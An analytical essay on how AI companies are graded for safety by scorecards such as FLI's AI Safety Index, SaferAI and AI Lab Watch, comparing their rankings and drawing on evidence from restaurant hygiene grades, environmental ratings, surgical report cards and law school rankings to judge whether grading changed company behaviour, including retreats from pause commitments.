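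AI Lab Watch considers what companies do as well as what they promise, which can make a large difference to their scores. Stelling and colleagues note that the site gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while in their own ratings Meta was a point ahead. They attribute this to Meta's more explicit commitments on risk modelling and on monitoring models after release. DeepMind's framework relied more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

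After Stein-Perlman relaunched the site, readers argued about the numbers in the comments on *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*. One asked why the site had so many scores if its author regarded it mostly as a collection of information. Another called it silly to score companies by guesswork, and asked what 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. Stein-Perlman told the first reader that the numbers were "much better than nothing" and better than any existing substitute, and that a more cautious design would leave out real information. Someone who had worked on the site's design added that without numbers readers would face a huge amount of prose, and that they could use the numbers to find where companies differed most.

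The percentages are useful as a guide to the evidence, since a reader who sees one company at 60% and another at 5% on the same action knows where to click. They are much less informative as measurements. A company's AI Lab Watch score is the share of Stein-Perlman's recommended actions that it has taken, weighted by how important Stein-Perlman considers each one. DeepMind's 20% doesn't mean that its models have a 20% chance of being safe, or that it is four times as safe as Meta. Someone with a different list would get different percentages from the same facts. SaferAI's percentages have this problem too, although its written description of each level at least makes clear what a scorer meant by 50%.

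Stein-Perlman last updated AI Lab Watch on 15 September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, so its scores are more than a year old and leave out the new policies of 2026. The scorecard depends on one unpaid person, and updates can stop whenever that person turns to other work.

### Whether the scorecards agree

If scorecards by different groups put the companies in roughly the same order, that is some reason to think the order reflects the companies and not just the graders. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) and SaferAI published ratings on the same day in July 2025, which makes their scorecards easier to compare. For the five companies that both groups rated, the table compares SaferAI's scores at the time with the companies' order in FLI's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025).

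| Company | FLI rank | SaferAI score | SaferAI rank | Difference | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 35% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 33% | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 20% | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| xAI | 4 | 18% | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Meta | 5 | 22% | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The Spearman correlation measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For *n* companies, the formula subtracts from 1 six times the sum of the squared differences, divided by *n*(*n*² − 1). The squared differences here add up to 6, so:

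1 − (6 × 6) / (5 × 24) = 1 − 36/120 = 0.70

Five companies are too few to prove much, even though the agreement looks fairly strong. Five companies can be ranked in 120 ways, and 14 of those would match FLI's ranking at least this well, so a random ranking would do as well about 12% of the time.

The result is also sensitive to small changes in rank. In its July 2026 index, FLI put Meta above xAI. If SaferAI's order had stayed the same, that swap would have raised the correlation from 0.70 to 0.90. All the agreement in 2025 came from the top two places, which both scorecards gave to Anthropic and OpenAI. Among the other three companies, FLI's order was Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta, and SaferAI's was Meta, Google DeepMind, xAI, which gives a correlation of −0.5.

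Timing may explain part of the difference. FLI finished its scoring in early July, before xAI released Grok 4, so its reviewers could not consider the missing model card.

The scorecards are also not independent of each other. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) based the safety frameworks domain of its December 2025 edition on SaferAI's indicators, and SaferAI also supplied evidence for the July 2026 edition. For its existential safety domain, FLI used AI Lab Watch's list of companies' safety research, adding newer work and companies not on the list. FLI's own reviewers assigned the grades in both editions. Even so, if SaferAI overlooked something in a framework, FLI's reviewers may well have overlooked it too, and the two scorecards would then agree because of a shared oversight.

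Scorecards that draw on the same evidence can still reach different verdicts. In July 2026, FLI's reviewers gave Google DeepMind a C for its safety framework and Meta a C-, whereas Stelling and colleagues' paper had ranked Meta higher. Both companies had issued new frameworks in the meantime, so the reviewers may have been responding to real changes, or they may have read similar documents differently.

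Fund managers choose investments using ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance, and the agencies that produce these ratings also disagree. *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), by Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon, compared six agencies. The correlation between two agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. By that standard, a correlation of 0.70 would be a good result for FLI and SaferAI. But the ESG figures cover hundreds of companies, so chance affects them far less.

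Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon also attributed 56% of the divergence between agencies to measurement, meaning that agencies assessed the same quality in different ways. Scope accounted for 38%, because some agencies considered matters that others left out, and weights accounted for only 6%. They also found that an agency's overall opinion of a company influenced its scores on particular matters.

Differences in scope probably cause more of the disagreement between AI scorecards than reviewers' overall opinions of a company do, since SaferAI considers one kind of document and FLI considers 37 indicators. Disagreement of this kind can be useful. For example, it can show that Meta has a fairly detailed framework but a poor grade for governance, which a single ranking would hide. The influence of overall opinion is more worrying for FLI, whose reviewers see all of a company's evidence in a domain before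 choosing one letter grade.

A correlation between rankings also doesn't measure how good the companies are. Anthropic came first in the 2023 review on the website of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence with 82%, and first in SaferAI's later ratings with 34%. The second score is lower because SaferAI used a deliberately demanding standard from older industries, while the 2023 reviewers used the UK government's looser list. The 2023 reviewers published their spreadsheet, in which readers can enter other scores and see how the totals change.

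### A safety index for models

Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, introduced the Artificial Analysis Safety Index on 1 December 2026 in *Toward a safer future* (2026). Its name is very similar to that of FLI's index, but it measures something different, which is how reliably each model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The harmless requests are included because otherwise a model that refused everything would come first. The score combines five sets of tests, one of which uses common tricks for getting around a model's refusals, and gives refusals more weight than helpful answers.

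The index is meant to help customers choose a model. For now it covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, and leaves out matters of judgement such as bias and manipulation. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services. It runs open models itself, without the safety filters that a developer or customer might add.

A company could easily rank very differently on this index and on FLI's. Artificial Analysis does not assess whether a company would stop development if a model became dangerous, how it treats whistleblowers, or whether it has any plan for controlling AI more capable than its staff, so a company with no safety framework could rank first.

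## How ratings change the organisations they rate: evidence from other fields

An AI company that gets a low grade from FLI or SaferAI doesn't have to change anything. It will probably change only if people it depends on might act on the grade, or if its own managers dislike being behind. Researchers have studied how ratings affect factories, restaurants, surgeons and law schools. In each field, at least some of those rated changed what they did after being graded, though not always in the way the graders wanted.

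### Who can act on a grade

Customers can put pressure on a company if they see the grade when they choose, care about what it measures and have somewhere else to go. Diners who see a bad hygiene score can usually eat elsewhere. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review website Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that showing hygiene scores on Yelp reduced purchase intentions at low-scoring restaurants by 12% compared with higher-scoring ones. A special warning for the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9% and made a restaurant less likely to receive a second warning.

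Those diners were protecting themselves. A business that buys AI benefits from a more capable model, but everyone shares the risk that the developer loses control of a later one. Buyers therefore have a much stronger reason to act on a grade for privacy or harmful answers than on a grade for existential safety.

Pressure from recruits and staff works if they have scarce skills the company needs, care about safety, and have good offers elsewhere. Some AI researchers meet these conditions, so a grader may have more success with them than with customers. A low grade could also backfire by driving away the employees who worry most about danger and leaving those who worry less.

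Investors respond to a bad grade if they think it predicts losses, or if they have chosen to avoid badly behaved companies. Sharkey and Bromley (2015), in *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?*, note that a poor environmental rating may suggest future clean-up costs even to investors who do not care about the environment. A poor safety grade could similarly make an AI company's investors worry about lawsuits. But selling shares in one AI company does not protect anyone from a global catastrophe the company causes, so a poor grade for existential safety gives investors little financial reason to sell.

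Grades can help a regulator decide which company to examine, and a company may improve in the hope of avoiding that attention. This requires a regulator with legal power over the practices the scorecard covers and enough interest to use it. Rivals can copy a high-scoring company only if they can see what it did and afford to do the same.

Managers may also want a better rank for its own sake. *Rating the rankings* (Espeland and Sauder, 2009) describes universities reacting to a change of rank with anything from champagne and bonuses to emergency meetings and fears of dismissal. A safety scorecard can draw on this motive only if managers care about their rank on it. AI companies also compete on leaderboards of model capability, and a manager who has to choose may prefer to rank well on those.

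### Restaurant grades and a disputed fall in illness

The best-known success for public grading comes from Los Angeles County. In November 1997, a local television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county voted to make restaurants display their hygiene inspection results, and inspectors began issuing grade cards on 16 January 1998. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. The county had already inspected restaurants for many years, so the main change was that customers could see the results.

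*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) combined inspection records from 1996 to 1998 with confidential sales tax data for 13,544 restaurants. Before restaurants had to display hygiene grade cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its hygiene. Once display was compulsory, revenue rose 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell 1% at those with a C. Average revenue was about $260,000 a year, so an A was worth nearly $15,000 a year.

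Jin and Leslie found that restaurant hygiene scores rose by 4.4 points, or 5.3%, where restaurants had to display their inspection cards, after allowing for changes in the scoring rules. Some cities in the county took months to make display compulsory, and until then restaurants there could choose whether to show their cards. Their scores still rose by 3.25 points, nearly as much, perhaps because owners expected the compulsory rule to reach them soon.

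Higher scores do not prove that kitchens were cleaner, because inspectors may become more lenient once a restaurant's income depends on the result. To check, Jin and Leslie looked at hospital admissions and estimated that the cards had reduced foodborne illness by 20%. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that nearly 30 jurisdictions have introduced restaurant grading since then, and that people cited the fall in illness in 61% of the policy debates it identified.

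Ho and colleagues showed that the fall probably had another cause. They extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before Los Angeles introduced its cards. Cases were already falling as the outbreak receded. When they applied the original method to other southern Californian counties, which had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent effect. They did not re-examine the results for scores and revenue.

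Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained in a reply that foodborne illness had fallen in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California. They accepted that it had not fallen significantly compared with the rest of the south, but suggested that the grade cards might also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, found this implausible because southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles. Any benefit should have appeared in Los Angeles first and spread gradually, but illness fell just as quickly throughout the region. The outbreak is a more convincing explanation for the fall. Its main source seems to have been a single large egg ranch, and the state tightened its egg safety rules afterwards.

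The grades changed restaurants' revenue and scores, but there is no good evidence that fewer people fell ill. Researchers could at least test this, because hospitals record cases of food poisoning. There is no comparable record for loss of control over AI. A decade without a catastrophe could mean that companies were careful, or only that their models were not yet capable enough to cause one. Smaller incidents provide some evidence, but they may be weak evidence of how a company would handle a much more capable system. If FLI's grades for existential safety rose next year, researchers could not tell by counting catastrophes whether the companies had become safer or had only written better documents.

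Leslie did not expect the restaurant result to apply everywhere. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005), he gave the example of health maintenance organisations, a type of American health insurer. Some customers want the cheapest insurer and others want the best care at any price, so one grade would not mean the same thing to all of them, whereas almost every diner wants a clean kitchen. AI customers differ more than diners do, since some want low prices, some want the most capable model, and some want one they can run and modify themselves.

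### Cheap improvements and a regulator in the background

Companies are more likely to respond to a bad grade when they can improve cheaply. The evidence comes from the ratings of KLD Research and Analytics, which assessed companies' social and environmental performance for investors. In 2001 it extended its ratings to the 1,000 largest companies in a broad index of US shares, and in 2003 to the index's 2,000 smaller ones. Companies did not apply to be rated, so the results could not be skewed by companies signing up because they already planned to improve.

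In *How firms respond to being rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) expected poorly rated companies to respond most, especially those that could improve at low cost or had more to gain from improving. According to Sharkey and Bromley, Chatterji and Toffel found that newly rated companies with poor ratings tended to cut toxic emissions more than unrated or better-rated companies.

Many ways of cutting emissions cost little or save money. Sharkey and Bromley give the example of an electrical equipment company that released less copper by cutting its wire more accurately. A chemicals company told supervisors to look for leaks every four hours.

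AI companies can also take some fairly simple steps immediately, which a United Nations University article on the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) first index calls "low-hanging fruit". According to FLI, OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind in the next edition partly by publishing its whistleblower policy and giving FLI more information. Fixing leaks at a factory reduces the poison it releases, but publishing a policy may not make an AI company's models any easier to control. In the United Nations University article, Stuart Russell, one of FLI's reviewers, says that no current activity provides "any kind of quantitative guarantee of safety".

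Sharkey and Bromley's own study asked whether a company also responds when its competitors receive ratings. They followed 252 companies from 2000 to 2004, which gave them 854 yearly observations, and compared each company with itself over time. For every additional percentage point of a company's competitors that had a rating, its emissions were about 6.6% lower. This compounds, so for ten percentage points the estimate is:

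1 − *e*^(−0.068 × 10) = 0.49, or 49% lower emissions

That result is suspiciously large, and its direction is more credible than its size. Emissions were generally falling while KLD was rating more companies, and Sharkey and Bromley could adjust only for a steady trend, not for anything unusual about particular years.

The average also hides big differences between companies. The table shows which ones had significantly lower emissions when more of their competitors had ratings:

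| Company's own rating | Less regulated industry | Highly regulated industry | Less competitive market | More competitive market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Good, mixed or neutral | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unrated | No | Yes | No | No |

Companies with poor ratings, the ones a grader would most like to change, responded to their competitors' ratings only under strict regulation or strong competition. Sharkey and Bromley concluded that ratings are better seen as complementing regulation and competition than as replacing them. They called these comparisons preliminary, and only about 8% of the observations, roughly 70, came from companies with poor ratings.

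Frontier AI is competitive, but competition did not always help ratings reduce emissions. In competitive markets where an average share of competitors had ratings, companies with poor ratings increased their emissions relative to unrated ones. Sharkey and Bromley suggest that these companies may have put market success before the environment. Max Tegmark of FLI made a similar point about AI in Tech Brew's *AI labs score poor marks in safety group’s latest report card* (2025), saying that even well-meaning companies have an incentive to rush out products before their competitors do. Whether competition helps or hurts a grader depends on whether buyers switch to safer companies or faster ones.

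AI regulation is much weaker than the regulation of toxic chemicals in these studies. US factories above a certain size had to report their releases of about 650 chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency, which inspected sites and could fine companies for breaking the reporting rules. Sharkey and Bromley checked whether companies had lied about their releases. If they had, the improvements should have been smaller in states with more frequent inspections, but they were not.

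Fortune (2025) reported that Tegmark blamed a lack of regulation for letting the AI race override safety. California's disclosure law gives graders some official support, but companies' safety frameworks lack the comparable figures that the factories' emissions reports provided.

### Improving the score instead of the work

A surgeon can lower the death rate among their patients by operating better, or by operating on healthier people. This became a practical problem when New York and Pennsylvania published report cards on heart bypass surgery. In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) studied the effects with national data from Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. They looked at all patients at risk of needing heart surgery, including those whom surgeons turned away, who do not appear in the surgeons' results.

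The report cards' one clear benefit was better matching of patients with hospitals. But doctors and hospitals also became more selective about whom they operated on, and healthier patients got more bypass operations in place of other treatments. Overall, the report cards led to more spending on care and worse health, particularly for sicker patients. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had left patients and society worse off, at least in the short run. Anyone who saw only the surgeons' published death rates could have thought that heart care was improving.

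An AI company could similarly avoid investigations whose results might embarrass it. FLI partly guards against this by giving companies credit for testing their models and for inviting outsiders to test them. But a company that looks less hard for misuse of its models will still have fewer incidents to disclose.

Law schools reorganised much of their work around the U.S. News & World Report rankings. In *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007) and later articles, the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed law school administrators, employers and alumni to study the rankings' effects. Reactivity is the way people and organisations change their behaviour because they are measured, for better or worse. As Sharkey and Bromley summarise the research, the schools first condemned the rankings, but applicants and employers found them useful for comparing schools. The schools could not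 risk losing their support, so they turned to activities that would improve their rank even when the benefit to students was less clear.

The schools broke their rank down into its components, worked out which ones they could control, and concentrated on those. Some set targets for new students' test scores and grades and developed an admissions formula to meet them. Such targets give a school a reason to reject a promising applicant with a low test score.

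According to a forum post titled *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, Tegmark told a journalist in December 2024 that he hoped company executives would view FLI's index as universities view the U.S. News rankings. He said the executives might not enjoy being graded, but would feel driven to do better the next year if the grades attracted attention.

Espeland and Sauder's research supports Tegmark on one point, since the law schools responded to the rankings even though they resented them. But they responded because applicants and employers were using the rankings to make decisions. So far, there is little sign that any similar group routinely chooses between AI companies by their FLI grades. If one did, the law schools' experience suggests that companies would study the 37 indicators and start with whatever was easiest to change.

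Chasing a better grade would not always be bad. A company that publishes a whistleblower policy only to improve its grade has still published the policy, and its staff can use it. Chasing a grade does harm when a company satisfies the indicator without serving its purpose, as when it writes a detailed plan that nobody intends to follow. FLI makes precise gaming harder by letting its reviewers choose their own weights, so a company can't calculate exactly how much each change would raise its grade. But the grades rest largely on companies' public policies and their own disclosures, as Axios pointed out, and companies control both.

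Small differences in rank can also grow over time. Data on law schools from 1996 to 2003 show that rankings affected where applicants went, which changed the schools' student bodies and so their later ranks. Differences that began as statistical noise could therefore become real. An AI company that ranks first might similarly attract more safety researchers, publish more safety research and receive a better grade for it. Its lead would then come partly from the ranking itself, although the additional research could still be useful.

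### The bottom and the top of the table

The evidence is mixed on whether the worst-rated companies respond most to ratings. They have more to fix, and usually cheaper ways to fix it, so they might be expected to feel the most pressure. Chatterji and Toffel's result fits this expectation. But in Sharkey and Bromley's data, poorly rated and better-rated companies both cut emissions more than unrated companies did, with no statistically significant difference between the two rated groups.

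Mistral is the clearest example of a low-rated AI company that could make easy improvements. It lacks a safety framework and a whistleblower policy, and whether it writes them will depend on whether customers, governments or staff hold their absence against it.

The highest-rated company has less to gain from improving, and praise may make it complacent. *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) describes research that found that companies rated as generous later gave less to charity. It is uncertain whether AI companies would respond the same way, because cutting donations is much easier than dismantling a safety team and staff would object to it less.

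Sharkey and Bromley's table provides very little evidence about leaders, even though the better-rated companies responded in every setting. Most companies in that group had neutral ratings, and only 4.7% of the rated companies in the sample had good ratings in 2004.

How much pressure a leader feels also depends on what its audience rewards. In Los Angeles, a restaurant with a B could gain about 5% in revenue by reaching 90 points, whatever its neighbours scored. Once it had an A, a rise from 91 to 99 did not change the card in its window. A relative rank has a similar limit at first place. If Anthropic had dropped a full letter in both risk assessment and safety frameworks in FLI's July 2026 index, its score would have been:

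2.66 − 2/6 = 2.33

Anthropic would still have come first, just ahead of OpenAI's 2.28. If it had instead raised its existential safety grade from a D+ to a B+, its score would have risen to 2.99 and its overall grade from a C+ to a B-, but its rank would have stayed the same. Readers who look only at the ranking give Anthropic no reason to make that effort, unless OpenAI is about to catch up, as it was in SaferAI's ratings.

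## What AI companies did after they were graded

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has graded six companies in all four editions of its index, over about nineteen months. If public grades push companies to improve, some sign of it should be visible by now. The table starts with the scores in *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) and covers every company FLI has graded more than once.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
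|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |

The three leaders improved quickly and then stopped improving. Their average score rose from 1.67 to 2.17 by July 2025 and to 2.35 by December 2025, then slipped to 2.32. The other companies followed no common trend. Meta improved in every edition, while xAI improved and then fell below its first score. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled in the second half of 2025 and then fell by more than half.

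### How far the scores can be compared

FLI changed its indicators and its panel in every edition:

| Edition | Indicators | Reviewers | Companies that answered FLI's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 42 | 7 | xAI, Zhipu AI (2 of 6) |
| July 2025 | 33 | 6 | OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu AI (3 of 7) |
| December 2025 | 35 | 8 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Z.ai (5 of 8) |
| July 2026 | 37 | 7 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Z.ai (5 of 9) |

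Some indicators also moved between domains. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) counted lobbying under governance and gave Anthropic an A- in that domain. FLI's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025 Edition* (2025) counted companies' work on regulation under information sharing, and Anthropic's governance grade fell to a B-. The move probably explains part of that drop, because FLI considered Anthropic relatively supportive of regulation.

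The scale for existential safety changed too. To earn a C in 2024, a company needed a strategy that would probably prevent a catastrophe from superintelligent AI. By July 2026, it needed only a basic strategy with a few measurable safeguards. Even on this easier scale, Anthropic got a D+ and Google DeepMind got a D, the same grades as in 2024.

Reviewers' knowledge of Chinese regulation may partly explain the Chinese companies' grades. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute warned that it was judging companies by norms of self-governance that are less prominent in China. The December edition came with an explanation of Chinese regulation, which may have helped DeepSeek's grade.

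A company's grade can change even when its safety framework does not. OpenAI last updated its framework in April 2025, and reviewers gave it a C that July and a C+ in the next two editions. xAI's framework dates from August 2025, and its grade fell from a D+ in December to a D in July 2026. A one-step change like these in a single domain moves the overall score by 0.05 to 0.07, so the leading companies' small declines in July 2026 could easily be noise.

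The early gains are too large to dismiss in this way, but most of Anthropic's came from two domains. The calculation below compares Anthropic's exact scores in 2024 with the lowest values that its B+ and B- in July 2026 can stand for:

Information sharing: (3.3 − 1.63) / 6 = 0.28

Safety frameworks: (2.7 − 1.67) / 6 = 0.17

Two domains together account for about 0.45 of Anthropic's overall rise of 0.53, and both depend heavily on what a company publishes. In 2024 FLI also lowered a company's transparency grade by one step if it did not engage with the survey. Later editions made survey engagement an ordinary indicator, so some of the early improvement may come from the end of that penalty.

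### What companies did at FLI's request

A company that improves after a bad grade may have changed for another reason, and companies rarely explain why they change. The most useful clue is often a change that meets a scorecard criterion nobody else asks companies to meet.

The clearest change after companies were graded was that more of them answered FLI's survey. In 2024 OpenAI declined to support the project, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta only pointed FLI to material they had already published. OpenAI answered the next survey, Anthropic and Google DeepMind answered the one after that, and Meta answered in 2026. FLI had told Meta in December 2025 that completing the survey was one way to improve its information sharing.

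Companies almost certainly filled in this survey because of the index, since no law or lawsuit requires them to. FLI also made the survey easier to complete by cutting it from 85 questions to 34 after the first edition. Three of the five respondents of December 2025, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai, had answered before, although Cumming described all five as taking part for the first time.

Tegmark told Axios in July 2026 that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that the level of participation showed that companies care. He talks to people at these companies and may well be right, but he runs the organisation that publishes the grades, and he did not name a decision that had changed. Participation had also stopped growing. Five companies answered in each of the last two editions, and xAI dropped out after answering three times.

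Publishing a whistleblowing policy comes closer to changing how a company treats its staff. In July 2025 FLI advised Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to publish theirs in full. By December Anthropic had given FLI more details and promised a public version soon, and by June 2026 it had published one. The timing is consistent with FLI having influenced Anthropic, and FLI has an indicator for publishing these policies. But California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, also protects whistleblowers at large developers, so FLI may have hastened a step that Anthropic already had reason to take.

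FLI presented OpenAI, which had already published its policy, as a model for the other companies. According to FLI, OpenAI published it only after the press revealed that it restricted what staff could say about the company, so journalists deserve most of the credit for its publication.

Other recommendations had mixed results:

| FLI's recommendation | First made in | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
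| Anthropic should publish its whistleblowing policy | July 2025 | Published |
| Google DeepMind and Meta should publish theirs | July 2025 | Some details shared, no full public policy |
| xAI should publish its policy | July 2025 | Not published |
| Meta should complete the survey | December 2025 | Completed |
| Z.ai should publish the safety framework it promised in Seoul | July 2025 | Not published |
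| Anthropic should replace qualitative danger thresholds with quantitative ones | December 2025 | FLI repeated the request |
| Every company should publish a first plan for controlling the advanced AI it intends to build | July 2025 | No explicit strategy at the three leaders |

The companies that followed FLI's advice mostly did so by answering questions or publishing a policy they already had. They resemble the factories that responded to environmental ratings with cheap improvements. A year after FLI made its most demanding request, for a plan to control superhuman AI, no company had produced anything FLI's reviewers would call a strategy.

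### New laws, new managers and lawsuits

Safety frameworks became longer and more common while FLI was grading them. In December 2024, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published one. Meta and xAI had published theirs by the end of 2025. Both had promised to do so at the Seoul summit, seven months before FLI's first grades, so the grades gave them at most another reason to keep that promise.

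The original frameworks may have spread by imitation. Anthropic (2026) observed that it released its own policy in September 2023 and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. Anthropic has an interest in presenting itself as the industry's example, but the order of events is correct, and FLI's index did not yet exist.

Legislation explains the newest documents better than the grades do. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) itself connected the fuller frameworks of 2026 with approaching deadlines in the United States and the European Union. Anthropic has also published a separate framework to meet its legal obligations. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, the same figures California uses in its law. It would be hard to find such a close match between a company's framework and FLI's recommendations.

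Google DeepMind's April 2026 update matched FLI's advice less closely. The company extended its framework to cover the internal use of models and misalignment, in which AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. FLI had asked mainly for measurable thresholds and clearer lines of authority, and it repeated both requests in July.

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between December 2025 and July 2026. Its grade for information sharing went from a D- to a D+ after it answered the survey, and its framework grade went from a D+ to a C- after it published a new framework that covers loss of control. Meta would have placed fourth even if its score had not improved, because its old score of 1.10 was higher than Z.ai's 0.88 and xAI's 0.65.

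FLI's reviewers noticed that Meta had begun to take the risks of advanced AI more seriously after a change in its leadership. The new managers may have answered FLI's survey for the same reason they rewrote the framework, in which case the survey response would be a result of Meta's change in attitude, not its cause. Meta may also have rewritten the framework to meet compliance deadlines. The index probably influenced the survey response, but there is little evidence that it influenced anything else Meta did.

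xAI responded to low grades by doing less. In December 2025 FLI gave it a D and recommended broader risk assessments, more outside oversight and more testing before release. In July 2026 reviewers found "gaping holes" in its assessments, including no data on whether its models could carry out AI research. FLI also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

The biggest falls in xAI's grades were in governance, from a D to an F, and in information sharing, from a C to a D. Both grades depend partly on the survey, which xAI did not answer this time. They may therefore have fallen partly because xAI skipped the survey, even where its practices had not changed. But answering the 35 questions would have been an easy way to protect its grade, so xAI may not have cared much about it.

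Lawsuits also make it hard to credit the grades for improvements on current harms. OpenAI's grade in this domain fell from a B to a C- in December 2025, and Cumming attributed that edition's lower scores largely to incidents involving ChatGPT. FLI urged the company to do more to prevent suicide and psychosis among users. OpenAI's grade rose to a C in July 2026, but the family of Adam Raine, a user who died by suicide, had filed a wrongful-death suit months before FLI made its recommendation. Such a suit gives a company a far stronger reason to change its product than a low grade does.

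### Stanford's transparency scores

A second scorecard, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, covers a longer period. Rishi Bommasani, Kevin Klyman and colleagues at Stanford University introduced it in October 2023. They score each developer out of 100 for what it discloses about its main models, such as where the training data came from and how much computing power the company used.

| Edition | Average score out of 100 |
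|---|---|
| October 2023 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 40 |

The rise in 2024 is some of the best evidence that a scorecard can cause disclosure. Stanford's researchers asked developers to submit reports covering each indicator, and on average a developer disclosed previously unpublished information on about 17 of them. The researchers knew that the companies had disclosed this information for the index, so they did not have to infer the cause from timing.

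The average score then fell by 18 points in 2025, partly because the index had changed. The researchers added indicators on matters such as how companies acquire data and monitor the use of their models. They also assessed Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, and xAI scored only 14. The fall therefore overstates how much a typical company changed. Still, the researchers concluded that transparency had deteriorated, with companies most secretive about training data, computing power and the effects of their models after release.

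Disclosure about a model goes out of date when the company replaces the model. A developer that described the training data for its 2024 model has to decide again whether to describe the next model's data, which may interest competitors more. A whistleblowing policy, by contrast, stays public unless the company withdraws it.

The Stanford and Future of Life Institute (FLI) scores are not fully independent, because FLI used Stanford's 2024 results as one of its indicators in December 2024.

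### The retreat from pause commitments

In July 2026 FLI's panel found that the top four companies in the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all weakened or dropped their pause commitments. This is the most important change since grading began, and it is the opposite of what the graders wanted.

In December 2024, FLI had recorded earlier promises by three of the companies. OpenAI had said it would develop a model further only if safeguards kept the model's risk at "high" or below, except to make the model safer. Anthropic would restrict the training of more powerful models if it lacked the security its policy required. If a model reached a warning level before safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind would pause development or deployment, or could choose to take additional precautions instead. Reviewers already thought none of these promises was specific enough.

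By 2026, according to FLI, OpenAI's framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements in response to competitors. Google DeepMind had effectively voided its earlier promise, and Meta had also retreated. Anthropic received the harshest criticism. One reviewer wrote that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Anthropic made its change on 24 February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains it as a response to a collective action problem, in which each company's best choice depends on what the others do. Anthropic had previously promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whether or not its rivals did the same. It now argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.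 Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

In its announcement, Anthropic gave three further reasons. First, the danger thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results remained unclear. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which considers it "currently not possible" to protect a model against the most capable state hackers.

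Anthropic could have kept its promises on paper by defining the future safeguards so loosely that it would always meet them. It rejected that option as contrary to the purpose of the policy. Instead, it separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and kept two promises to delay development or deployment:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic believes it has lost its lead.
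- If every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that its own risk is contained, Anthropic will delay until it matches their level of protection.

If Anthropic and two rivals were about equally advanced, and one of the rivals could not show that its model was safe, neither promise would apply, because Anthropic would have no clear lead and not every competitor would have strong safety measures. This may be the most dangerous kind of race, and it seems realistic given FLI's grades.

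Anthropic softened the position slightly in April 2026, when it added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances too, though a promise to consider pausing gives outsiders very little to hold the company to. Anthropic described the addition as mostly a clarification, and the wording remains in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

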